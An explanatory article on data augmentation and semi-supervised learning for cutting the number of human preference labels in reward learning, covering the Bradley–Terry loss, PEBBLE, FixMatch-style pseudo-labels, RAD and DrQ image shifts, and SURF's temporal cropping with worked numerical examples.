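# Data augmentation and semi-supervised learning for reducing the human preference labels needed in reward learning

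## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and two ways to need fewer of them

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number attached to each step, and a programmer usually writes the function that computes it. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The function would have to compute how well the egg was cooked from sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Reward learning instead learns the function from human judgements. A person looks at two behaviours, or two answers from a language model, and picks the better one. A neural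 network called the reward model learns from many such choices to score preferred items higher, and the agent then trains on those scores.

Each such choice is called a comparison, or preference label, and takes up somebody's time. Two families of techniques are meant to reduce the number needed. Data augmentation makes altered copies of labelled comparisons, on the assumption that the answer would stay the same. Semi-supervised learning adds behaviour or text that nobody has judged, which a system generates in bulk during training anyway. Both have been used for much longer in image classification than with preferences, where the results are also harder to interpret, partly because researchers usually replace the person with a scripted teacher, a program that has access to the task's true reward and uses it to answer every comparison.

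### Where the shortage of labels comes from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of open research problems, described this problem a little before the current methods appeared. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The designers would like to reward the robot according to how pleased the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but no user has time to do that for every training example. The paper proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes (complete attempts at the task) but is judged on its performance in all of them. The scored episodes are either chosen by the agent or selected at random. The obvious baseline learns only from the scored episodes, which is very slow. The challenge is to learn almost as fast as if every episode were scored. As a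 first experiment, the paper suggests balancing a pole on a cart with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes.

Amodei and colleagues list several possible approaches, including a model that predicts reward and fills in the missing scores. Another combines that model with established semi-supervised or active learning so that the model needs less data. Later researchers did roughly this, using comparisons instead of scores.

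The proposal came under the heading of "scalable oversight", a term whose meaning has since changed. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists two difficulties under it: frequent human evaluation is expensive, and some behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate well. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) applies the term to supervising models whose knowledge or capability exceeds the supervisor's. Augmentation and semi-supervised learning help only with the expense. If a teacher cannot tell which of two book summaries is more faithful and labels the pair wrongly, augmentation repeats the wrong label on every altered copy.

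In the 2017 experiments, contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on an average comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 labels cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing in the same training run, and concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. That conclusion holds for clips that anyone can judge at a glance, but not for long documents or work that only a specialist can assess. Even in simulated robotics, later experiments used far more than 5,000 comparisons.

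Christiano and colleagues used comparisons, although a score out of ten would carry more information, because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tried training a reward model on the exact total reward of each clip, supplied by a program. On continuous control tasks (simulated robots whose joints move smoothly), a reward model trained on comparisons still did much better than one trained on the exact totals, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much. On Atari video games, neither was consistently better.

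### One turn of the loop

The agent acts in its environment according to its policy, the rule that turns what it observes into an action. A selection procedure takes short segments, each a run of states and actions, from the resulting experience and pairs them. A teacher watches each pair and prefers one segment, declares a tie, or declines to compare them, in which case the pair is dropped. The reward model is then refitted to all the answers so far, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to earn more predicted reward. The process then repeats with the updated policy.

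The fitting step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Write $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the reward model's score of one step and $R(\sigma)$ for the sum of those scores over a segment $\sigma$. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed for paired comparisons in the 1950s, gives the probability that the teacher prefers segment 1 to segment 2:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2))}}$$

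If the summed rewards are 2 and 1, the probability of preferring the first is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Equal sums give 0.5. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings determines the chance that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the probabilities agree with the recorded answers. Let $\mu$ be 1 if the teacher preferred segment 1, 0 if segment 2, and 0.5 for a tie. The cross-entropy loss for one comparison is

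$$L = -\big[\mu \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-\mu)\log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\big]$$

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the teacher preferred the first segment and 1.31 if the teacher preferred the second. Training widens the gap between the two sums in the first case and narrows it in the second. The gradient with respect to the gap has size 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so answers that the model already predicts change it little.

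Two properties of the formula affect how many labels a reward model needs. First, it depends only on the difference between the segments' total scores, so adding a constant to the score of every step has no effect if the segments are equally long. Second, a binary choice between two segments carries at most one bit of information. Segments in simulated locomotion are often 50 steps long, so each choice gives at most one bit about the scores of 100 steps. Other comparisons are needed to infer which of those steps explain the choice.

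The formula also assumes that the teacher errs often when two segments are close in reward and almost never when they are far apart. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, warns that the kind and degree of a real teacher's irrationality are unknown and that a wrong assumption about them can spoil the inference. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the 0.73 above to 0.71 and keeps every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95. Their scripted teacher, by contrast, always preferred the segment with more true reward, however small the margin.

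Their label counts became the reference point for later work. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were mixed on seven Atari games with 5,500 human comparisons each, and in Qbert the agent never got past the first level. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour with no ready-made reward function, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. In all cases, the teacher judged under 1% of the agent's experience. In the robotics tasks, a human label was between half as useful and just as useful as a scripted one, though each curve for human teachers came from a single run and the scripted curves were averages over several.

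The timing of the comparisons mattered as well as their number. When Christiano and colleagues collected all of them at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, because the improving agent soon reached situations that no comparison covered. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it played endless rallies. A method that uses fewer labels therefore still needs to collect some of them later in training.

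### PEBBLE

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) kept the Bradley–Terry model and its loss but changed the training procedure around them. Later methods for reducing the number of labels build on this procedure. For example, *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) changes only how PEBBLE fits the reward model.

Before the teacher sees anything, the agent explores by itself. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, and a person shown two clips of random twitching has little to go on. So for the first 10,000 steps PEBBLE pays the agent for novelty. The reward for visiting state $s$ is

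$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$$

where $s^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s$ among all the states visited so far. States far from anything familiar earn the most, which spreads the agent's behaviour out and approximately maximises the entropy of the states it visits. The first comparisons then involve clips that differ in some visible way.

The teacher compares pairs in sessions. In the locomotion tests with a four-legged robot and a limit of 1,400 labels, a session of 70 comparisons took place every 20,000 steps. PEBBLE uses an ensemble of three reward models. Disagreement-based selection takes the pairs on which the three models' predictions vary most. Entropy-based selection, PEBBLE's default, takes the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50:50. SURF went back to disagreement. The selection method seems to have a limited effect. Both schemes beat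 random selection on the four-legged robot, but neither did on two simpler locomotion tasks. Christiano and colleagues had already found that selecting pairs by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks.

Christiano and colleagues had trained the policy with on-policy algorithms, which learn from fresh experience and discard it after the update. These algorithms use data inefficiently but are reliable when the reward keeps changing. PEBBLE uses an off-policy algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores every step in a replay buffer and reuses it many times. Each new session with the teacher makes the stored rewards out of date, so PEBBLE recomputes every reward in the buffer after each update of the reward model. In tests on the four-legged robot with 1,400 comparisons, this relabelling alone brought a large improvement, and exploration before the first session added more.

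On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 scripted comparisons matched SAC trained on the true reward. The baseline, a reimplementation of the 2017 algorithm with a newer on-policy learner, received up to 2,100 comparisons but fell short of the same learner trained on the true reward. This is good evidence that PEBBLE as a whole reduces the labels needed, but weaker evidence about which component is responsible, because the two methods differ in their exploration, learning algorithm and choice of pairs. When Lee and colleagues gave the baseline the same exploration phase as PEBBLE, it improved on two of the three tasks.

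Robotic manipulation was hungrier. The label budgets there ran from 2,500 for easy tasks to 50,000 for the hardest. A scripted teacher answers 50,000 comparisons instantly, whereas contractors at three to five seconds each would need between 42 and 69 hours. Here the case for saving labels is much stronger than the $36 of 2017 suggests. (The authors also taught PEBBLE a few behaviours by hand, with at most 200 comparisons each.)

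### Environment steps and human labels

Papers in this area use "sample efficiency" for both the number of steps the agent takes in its environment before it performs well and the number of comparisons the teacher must answer. The two can change independently, and Lee and colleagues call the second "feedback efficiency". A simulated step uses almost no resources, while a step on a physical robot takes time and wears the hardware. In either case, a label requires a person's attention.

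Reusing stored experience mainly reduces the number of environment steps an agent needs. It can also reduce the number of labels, since a policy that learns quickly needs a teacher for less time, and Lee and colleagues argue that poor sample efficiency lowers feedback efficiency. But the link is indirect, because an agent that learns from a known reward needs no labels, so halving its steps does not reduce labeling.

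To measure how many labels a new method saves, researchers have to run the old method with several larger label budgets and find where it matches the new one. Suppose both methods get 400 comparisons and the new one performs better. This shows that the new method makes better use of 400 comparisons, but not how many the old one would need to catch up. It might need 500 or 5,000, or it might never catch up if something other than labels limits its performance. Christiano and colleagues could say that a human label was worth at least half a scripted one because they had run the scripted teacher with 350, 700 and 1,400 comparisons.

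### Altered copies, guessed labels and what each assumes

Data augmentation assumes that altering an example leaves its label unchanged. In image classification, people can often check this by eye, since a mirrored cat is still a cat. But *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) flipped images at random in every dataset except one of photographed house numbers, presumably because most digits are no longer valid when mirrored. For comparisons, swapping the two segments and reversing the answer is completely safe, but it is useless because the Bradley–Terry formula gives exactly the same loss either way. A useful alteration has to change something that affects the reward model's output, and that may change the correct label too. Temporal cropping, which SURF introduced, trains on randomly chosen sub-stretches of the two segments and assumes that the teacher's preference would be the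 same.

Using unlabelled data requires a stronger assumption. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, Grandvalet and Bengio (2004) show that unlabelled examples provide no information to a classifier that models only the label given the input, unless one assumes some relation between where the inputs lie and what their labels are. They assume that the classes are well separated, so that the boundary between them runs through a region with few examples. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. For two options, it is highest at 50:50 and falls to zero at certainty. Entropy minimisation applies the assumption by penalising the entropy of predictions for unlabelled examples, which pushes the boundary away from regions with many examples.

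Grandvalet and Bengio tested the entropy penalty in simulations with two overlapping clouds of points in 50 dimensions. Averaged over many settings, a classifier trained on the labelled points alone had an error rate of 14.9%. The entropy penalty lowered this to 14.1%, and a classifier with every label known reached 10.4%. Most of the gain came when the clouds barely overlapped. In another test, they drew the true boundary through the middle of each cloud, so the clusters did not match the classes. A rival method that relied on the clusters got steadily worse as unlabelled points were added. The entropy method did no harm, but only because its tuning procedure had set the weight of the penalty close to zero.

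This assumption doesn't fit preferences well. Pairs of segments need not fall into two well-separated groups, "first is better" and "second is better". An agent halfway through training produces many near ties.

A pseudo-label is a more direct use of the same idea. The current model predicts a label for an unlabelled example, and training treats the prediction as if a person had given it. Usually a confidence threshold $\tau$ decides which predictions to keep. In the notation of Sohn and colleagues, with $q$ for the predicted probabilities and $\hat q$ for the label that puts everything on the likeliest option, the loss for one unlabelled example is

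$$\mathbb{1}(\max(q) \ge \tau)\; H(\hat q, q)$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy and the first factor is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The assumption is that a confident model is usually right. For reward learning the supply of unlabelled pairs is practically endless, since a buffer of 1,000 segments already contains almost half a million of them.

The safest pseudo-labels to keep are also the ones that teach the model least. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a threshold of 0.95 admits only pairs whose summed rewards differ by about 2.9 or more. For these pairs, the gradient of the loss with respect to that difference has a magnitude of at most 0.05, compared with 0.27 in the earlier example. FixMatch avoids this problem by computing the pseudo-label on a lightly altered image, then training the model to give the same answer on a heavily distorted copy, where its prediction may be far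 less certain.

That is a form of consistency regularisation, which trains a model to give the same output for an example and its altered copy. Its basic form penalises the squared difference between the model's predictions for two random alterations of one example, so it needs no pseudo-label. Like augmentation, it assumes that the alterations leave the correct answer unchanged, but it applies that assumption where no human answer exists to correct a mistake. Kang, He and colleagues (2023), in *STRAPPER*, dispute the assumption for preferences, where a single fatal step can reverse a judgement.

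In image classification, the combination works well. With 250 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, plain pseudo-labelling misclassified 49.78% of the test images and FixMatch misclassified 5.07%. With 40 labelled images, four per class, FixMatch's error was 11.39%, although it varied by several percentage points depending on which images were labelled. Researchers in reward learning wanted to borrow the method because of results like these.

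The main danger in borrowing pseudo-labeling is confirmation bias. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, use the term for a model's overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels. A wrong prediction becomes a training label, and training on it makes the model more confident in the same error. One of their remedies, mixup, trains on weighted averages of two images and of their labels, which keeps the model from becoming overconfident. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, mixup cut the error from 11.40% to 7.16%. With 500 labels, the error under mixup was 32.10%. A batch of 100 training images then contained on average only one human-labeled image, and Arazo and colleagues had to guarantee a minimum number per batch to keep the pseudo-labels from overwhelming the human labels.

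So the bias is worst where labels are scarcest, which is also where pseudo-labels are most needed. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports the same pattern, again with images, and finds that the final result depends a good deal on the accuracy of the earliest pseudo-labels. A reward model starts from a handful of comparisons, so its earliest guesses are likely to be poor. Because an agent trains on the reward model's scores, an early error in them also changes how the agent behaves, and therefore which segments are available for the next round of guesses. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, since the photographs in CIFAR-10 stay the same whatever it predicts.

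## Image augmentation in ordinary reinforcement learning (RAD and DrQ)

Image augmentation became common in reinforcement learning in 2020, two years before SURF applied augmentation to comparisons. In that earlier work, the agent receives images of its task and the environment supplies the true reward at every step, so no human labels are needed, but experience is scarce. The results are still relevant to reward learning because a reward model that takes clips as input must also learn useful features from pixels with few examples.

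### Overfitting to pixels

A simulator can describe a robot to the agent as a short list of joint positions and velocities, or as a rendered image. With images, a neural network called the encoder must learn to turn pixels into features while the policy is still learning to act. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm inside PEBBLE, also trains a critic. This network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards discounted.

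SAC worked well when given joint positions but badly when given images. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) attributed much of the poor performance from images to overfitting. A short training run yields only 10,000 to 100,000 transitions from a few hundred attempts at the task, and neighbouring frames look almost the same. They trained SAC with five encoders of 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters, and performance fell as the encoder grew. When they randomly shifted the training images by a few pixels, all five encoders performed about equally well, and better than before.

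The replay buffer stores each 84 × 84 image unaltered. To shift an image drawn for a training batch, the program pads it by 4 pixels on every side, repeating the border pixels, and then cuts an 84 × 84 window at a random position from the resulting 92 × 92 image. The window can sit at 9 vertical and 9 horizontal positions, so there are 81 possible crops, one of which is the original image. The network trains on the crop with the stored action and reward unchanged. The program picks a new random position each time it draws the image. While acting, the agent sees unshifted images.

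Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) introduced RAD in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*. The method augments the images without changing the learning algorithm. An observation usually consists of three or four consecutive frames, from which the network can infer speed. RAD applies the same alteration to every frame in a stack, since different shifts would look like movement. They compared ten alterations, including crops, mirroring, rotation, blacked-out patches and several kinds of recolouring. Random cropping was the best by a wide margin on a task in which a two-legged robot learns to walk.

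A crop both moves the picture and hides its edges, so Laskin and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Nearly all the benefit came from the movement. On some tasks, placing a 100 × 100 image at random inside a 102 × 102 frame was enough, even though this allows only nine positions. Such a small shift adds almost no new information about the task, so it presumably helps mainly by stopping the encoder from memorising exact pixel patterns.

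### Averaging over shifted copies

DrQ, the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, uses the shifts a second time, inside the critic's training. It starts from a condition that a valid alteration $f$ has to meet:

$$Q(s,a) = Q(f(s,\nu),a) \quad \text{for all } s, a \text{ and } \nu$$

Here $\nu$ is the random part of the alteration, such as the size and direction of the shift. If the condition holds, any difference between the critic's estimates for two shifted copies of one image is an error, and averaging the estimates reduces it.

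The critic learns by comparing its estimate with a target, which consists of the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state. DrQ averages that second part over $K$ shifted copies of the next state $s'$:

$$y = r + \gamma \, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} Q\big(f(s',\nu'_k),\, a'_k\big)$$

In this formula $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $a'_k$ is the action that the policy chooses for the $k$-th copy. Suppose the reward is 0.8, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the critic estimates 50 for one copy and 54 for the other. A target from a single copy would be 50.30 or 54.26, depending on the draw, whereas the average gives 52.28. DrQ also averages the critic's loss over $M$ shifted copies of the current state, all with the same target:

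$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(Q(f(s,\nu_m),a) - y\big)^2$$

With $K = M = 1$, DrQ reduces to RAD, apart from the choice of alteration and settings. The main experiments on simulated robots used $K = M = 2$. Larger values generally improved results further, especially on harder tasks, but required more computing. Augmentation also let the agent learn more from each step. When Kostrikov and colleagues made four small updates per step instead of one large one, plain SAC overfitted even more on some tasks, while DrQ learned faster.

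### Gains in environment steps

Both groups tested their methods on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated physics tasks with a maximum score of 1,000 per episode. The table gives average scores over ten runs on six tasks. The DrQ column comes from Kostrikov and colleagues, and the other columns come from Laskin and colleagues.

| Task | SAC on images, 100,000 steps | SAC on images, 500,000 steps | RAD, 100,000 steps | DrQ, 100,000 steps | SAC on joint positions, 100,000 steps |
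|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger Spin | 224 | 192 | 856 | 901 | 811 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 200 | 419 | 828 | 759 | 835 |
| Reacher Easy | 136 | 145 | 826 | 601 | 746 |
| Cheetah Run | 130 | 197 | 447 | 344 | 616 |
| Walker Walk | 127 | 42 | 504 | 612 | 891 |
| Ball in Cup Catch | 97 | 312 | 840 | 913 | 746 |

Laskin and colleagues report a fourfold improvement over SAC on images. That is a ratio of scores at equal numbers of steps, so it doesn't measure how many steps augmentation saves. In their table, RAD scored higher after 100,000 steps than plain SAC did after 500,000 on all six tasks, so plain SAC would need more than five times the experience to catch up, if it ever could. But plain SAC is a weak baseline on images. A stronger baseline, which also trains SAC to reconstruct its input images, scored lower after 500,000 steps than RAD did after 100,000 on three of the six tasks and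 higher on the other three.

The last column gives scores for an agent that reads joint positions directly instead of interpreting pixels. RAD and DrQ come close to or exceed these scores on several tasks, so augmentation improves scores by removing most of the disadvantage of learning from images.

CURL, which appeared at the same time, uses augmentation differently. Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, take two random crops of every observation in a batch and train the encoder to match each crop with its partner among all the others. The matching needs no reward and runs alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. They also measured score and steps separately. After 100,000 steps, CURL's median score was 1.9 times that of Dreamer, a method that trains inside a learned model of its environment, while its advantage in data efficiency was 4.5-fold. The same experiment can thus yield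 two very different "improvements", depending on which quantity is held fixed. (Their figures for plain SAC are less useful, because the table repeats the same averages at 100,000 and 500,000 steps.)

RAD beat CURL on all six tasks at both budgets, which suggested that the improvement came from the crops and that the matching was unnecessary. But the comparison wasn't quite equal, because RAD's published scores came with larger images and a larger encoder than CURL's, as *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) notes. In that paper's own runs, which used the smaller images and encoder, RAD did not differ significantly from an agent with an automatically discovered auxiliary loss. Laskin and colleagues expected CURL to be more useful where rewards are sparse or missing, since its encoder can learn from any footage. Reward learning is closer to that situation than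 to the one in which they tested RAD.

Augmentation also helped on Atari games. Kostrikov and colleagues added random shifts and small brightness changes to a standard game-playing algorithm and trained it for 100,000 interactions on each of 26 games. The median score across games rose from 0.058 to 0.268, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. Scores improved on 24 games and fell on two, Assault and Private Eye.

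Yarats, Fergus and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Visual Continuous Control*, tested DrQ's successor, DrQ-v2, on 24 tasks. They used it to train a simulated humanoid to walk from images alone, in about 30 million steps and 86 hours on one graphics processor. It was the first method without a learned model of the environment to do this. In their ablations on three tasks, much of the improvement over DrQ came from changes unrelated to augmentation: a different base algorithm, targets that look three steps ahead, a replay buffer ten times larger and a schedule that reduces random exploration over time. The only change to the augmentation was to smooth the shifted image by averaging neighbouring pixels. Yarats and colleagues say that this consistently helped, but the ablations don't test it separately.

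These scores are now out of date, but the technique is still in use. *V-Simba* (2026) treats DrQ-v2 as a strong baseline and identifies its simple network as the main part to improve. *Now You See That* (2026), on humanoid robots that use raw images to walk, calls augmentation a fundamental technique. For depth cameras, it recommends reproducing the sensor's real faults, such as noise that grows with distance.

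### Alterations that change the answer

Mirroring an image is a clear case of an invalid augmentation. Suppose a robot arm turns left toward a target and receives a high reward. Mirroring the image moves the target to the right but leaves the stored action and reward unchanged, so the critic learns to assign a high value to turning away from the target. Mirroring the action as well fixes this only if the robot and the task are symmetric. Preference labels have the same problem. If a teacher prefers the clip in which a car turns left, as instructed, mirroring both clips makes the recorded preference wrong.

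Kostrikov and colleagues warn that flips and rotations, which are harmless in most image classification, would often fail to preserve the reward in control tasks. Shifts are safer because they move the arm and the target together, keeping their relative position the same. A shift would still be wrong in a task that rewards an absolute position on the screen or has something important at the very edge.

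Laskin and colleagues measured the effect of different augmentations in StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooting game. They trained agents on 100 levels and tested them on the full range of levels. Without augmentation the agent scored 18.0. Mirroring reduced this to 13.1, rotation by multiples of 90 degrees to 9.7, and a random filter that recolours the whole image to 7.4. Covering small patches with random colours raised it to 22.4. Recolouring lowered the score more than mirroring did, even though it leaves every object where it was. In a variant of another game, CoinRun, where the test levels had unfamiliar colours and backgrounds, the same filter helped more than cropping. Each StarPilot figure is the average of only three runs, and with 200 training levels mirroring did not measurably lower the score.

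The right alteration depends on the task, and researchers often find it by trial. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024), a benchmark of picture puzzles, uses greyscale conversion and shuffled colour channels instead of shifts, based on preliminary tests. Other work aims to determine automatically what can be altered. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) describes a method called TLDA, which leaves the pixels that matter to the task unchanged and alters the rest. It identifies the pixels that matter by their large Lipschitz constants, which measure how strongly an output responds to a change in its input.

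Strong augmentation can hurt learning even when it is valid. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that it can make the critic's estimates noisy. *DeGuV* (2025) argues that augmentation inevitably enlarges the set of states an agent must learn about and so reduces sample efficiency. The apparent conflict with RAD and DrQ comes from a difference in aims. A shift of four pixels speeds up learning in a fixed environment, while heavy changes to colour and background prepare an agent for surroundings it hasn't seen.

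In tests on physical robots, *Augmentron* (2026) replaced half of the real training data with augmented data, keeping the total amount the same. The success rate over 150 attempts rose from 66.7% to 76.7% in familiar conditions, and from 18.0% to 45.3% when distracting objects were present.

### A test against a well-tuned baseline

In *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022) tested whether elaborate methods for learning image features help with imitation learning (learning by copying an expert) when demonstrations are scarce. They tried five such methods, including one related to CURL, on ten tasks from three collections. Most experiments used behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action from the current image.

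On average, the feature-learning methods beat plain behavioral cloning, but behavioral cloning with well-tuned image augmentation did about as well as they did. If the baseline had left out augmentation, researchers would have wrongly credited feature learning for the improvement. The same mistake is possible with any preference method that combines augmentation with another technique.

Augmentation itself had large effects, some of them harmful. It raised the score on Reacher Easy from 452 to 874, and on unseen levels of the game Fruitbot from 2.2 to 13.7. On Finger Spin, where a robotic finger has to spin an object, it lowered the score from 940 to 730. Chen and colleagues explain that the relevant objects in Finger Spin never change position, so training on shifted images doesn't help, and that the finger's angle determines the best action, so rotated images are misleading.

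They also tested generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which is closer to reward learning. In GAIL, a network called the discriminator learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent is rewarded when the discriminator misclassifies its behaviour as the expert's. They augmented only the discriminator's images. This raised the score from 0 to 868 on Finger Spin, where augmentation had harmed cloning, and from 75 to 449 on Cheetah Run, but had little consistent effect on the Procgen games. Whether augmentation helps therefore depends on which network receives the augmented images, as well as on the task.

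A discriminator serves as a reward model, so this is the most encouraging result for augmenting reward models. The evidence is still indirect, though. Chen and colleagues caution that a discriminator doesn't generally converge to a valid reward function. Its labels also don't have to come from people, because the program records which images came from the expert.

### From the critic to the reward model

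RAD, CURL, DrQ and DrQ-v2 reduce the number of environment steps needed to learn from a known reward. None of them has a reward model, so their experiments cannot test whether augmentation would reduce the number of comparisons needed to train one. DrQ's target averages the estimate of future value over augmented copies of the next image, which makes that estimate less noisy but leaves the reward $r$ unchanged. This is fine when $r$ is exact, but if $r$ comes from a reward model that scores some bad behaviour too highly, a better critic learns the wrong value sooner.

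The critic also gets far more supervision than the reward model. On Cheetah Run, where the agent repeats each action four times, 100,000 environment steps give the critic 25,000 observations, each with an exact reward. PEBBLE's reward model had 1,400 comparisons in its locomotion tests. With so little data, a reward model that takes images as input may well overfit even more than a critic does, and shifting the images could reduce that overfitting too. Shifting each segment of a labelled pair independently would give 81 × 81, or 6,561, versions of a single comparison. But the shifts add no information about which of the 50 steps in the preferred segment made the teacher choose it.

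PEBBLE's locomotion agents take joint positions as input, so there is no image to shift. Laskin and colleagues tried augmenting such inputs by multiplying them by random factors. On a walking task this raised SAC's average score from −382 to 806, but batch normalisation, a standard rescaling inside the network, reached 751 without augmentation. Adding random noise to the inputs reduced the score on a hopping task from 2,021 to 19. Two years later, *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* still described progress with augmentation as limited to images.

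According to *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026), researchers understand well where to apply augmentation in conventional reinforcement learning from images, but had not studied whether to apply it to the policy, the critic or both when training large models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. In an agent that learns from comparisons, augmentation can also be applied to the reward model. Isolating its effect there would require augmenting only the reward model's inputs and keeping the agent the same. SURF, which includes some experiments from pixels, relies mainly on temporal cropping rather than image augmentation.

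## Pseudo-labels and cropped clips in simulated control (SURF)

SURF applies augmentation and pseudo-labels to the reward model, whereas RAD and DrQ applied augmentation to the agent. The reward model also trains on pairs of segments that no teacher has compared, and it receives every pair, labelled or not, as randomly cropped clips. Park and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, temporal cropping was the first augmentation designed specifically for learning a reward. They left the rest of PEBBLE unchanged, so the same procedure could be used in other methods that learn from comparisons.

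### One loss for labelled and unlabelled pairs

PEBBLE fits its reward model by minimising the cross-entropy loss over the pairs that the teacher has compared. Write $L(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, y)$ for that loss on one pair, where $y$ is the teacher's answer. SURF adds a second term for pairs without an answer:

$$L^{\text{SSL}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, L(\sigma_l^1, \sigma_l^2, y) \;+\; \lambda \; \mathbb{1}(c > \tau)\; L(\sigma_u^1, \sigma_u^2, \hat y) \,\Big]$$

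The subscripts $l$ and $u$ mark labelled and unlabelled pairs. For an unlabelled pair, the pseudo-label $\hat y$ favours the segment that the reward model's Bradley–Terry prediction gives a better than even chance of being preferred. That probability is the confidence $c$, and the pair is used in training only if $c$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Pseudo-labels cannot express a tie, as a teacher's label can, so training excludes unlabelled pairs with similar predicted rewards.

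At each session with the teacher, SURF draws unlabelled pairs at random from the replay buffer. It draws 100 times as many as the labelled pairs if the whole label budget is under 1,000 comparisons, and ten times as many otherwise. The buffer could supply far more, but Park and colleagues limited the number to keep training fast. To choose pairs for the teacher, SURF draws ten times as many candidates as it needs and keeps those on which the three reward models disagree most. The teacher therefore mostly judges pairs that are hard for the current reward models, while the pseudo-labels go to pairs that are easy for them.

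For each update, the program takes a batch of labelled pairs and four times as many unlabelled ones, because many of the unlabelled pairs will fall below the confidence threshold. It crops the labelled pairs and keeps their labels. For each unlabelled pair, it computes the pseudo-label and the confidence, then crops the two clips and trains the reward model to predict the same label from the crops. FixMatch works in much the same way with images.

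The program recomputes the pseudo-labels at every update, so a pair can lose its pseudo-label or get the opposite one as the teacher gives more answers. This gives the reward model a chance to recover from early mistakes, although training on its own wrong pseudo-labels tends to reinforce them (confirmation bias).

### What the threshold lets through

Park and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.999 for three of their nine tasks and to 0.99 for the other six. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the confidence depends only on the gap $d$ between the two summed rewards, so the threshold amounts to a minimum gap:

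$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} > \tau \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d > \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

The gap must exceed $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ for $\tau = 0.99$ and $\ln 999 \approx 6.9$ for $\tau = 0.999$.

Small differences per step can produce these gaps because the reward model's scores are summed over the whole segment. Each step's score lies between −1 and 1, so a 50-step segment can total anything from −50 to 50. An average difference of 0.092 per step reaches the lower threshold, and 0.138 reaches the higher one. Suppose the reward model scores one way of walking at 0.40 per step and another at 0.30. Over 50 steps the gap is 5.0 and the confidence is 0.993, so this pair would get a pseudo-label at a threshold of 0.99 but not at 0.999.

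A confidence of 0.99 also doesn't mean that 99% of such pseudo-labels are correct. With only 100 comparisons from a teacher that makes no mistakes, the reward model may well rank every labelled pair correctly. Doubling all its scores would then double every gap and lower the loss on every labelled pair, so further training tends to stretch the scores towards their limits. Confidence in the unlabelled pairs rises as well, although the teacher has supplied no new answers. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for human error would have kept confidence below both of SURF's thresholds, because it caps every prediction at 0.95.

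It isn't obvious why even a correct pseudo-label should help, since the loss at a confidence of 0.99 is only 0.01, compared with 0.69 for an undecided pair. A reviewer raised this question, according to *PbRL*, a set of Chinese-language reading notes on the paper and its public peer review. The reply was that pseudo-labelling with a high threshold is well established and widely used in semi-supervised learning, which is true but doesn't explain the gain.

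One possible explanation is that cropping makes the pairs harder. A pair with a gap of 5 has a loss of 0.007, but if the crops reduce the gap to 3, the loss rises to 0.049. This can't be the whole explanation, because pseudo-labels also helped in an experiment without cropping. Another possibility is that once the reward model has fitted its 100 labelled pairs, their gradients are just as small. The unlabelled pairs could then substantially affect the scores because there are far more of them.

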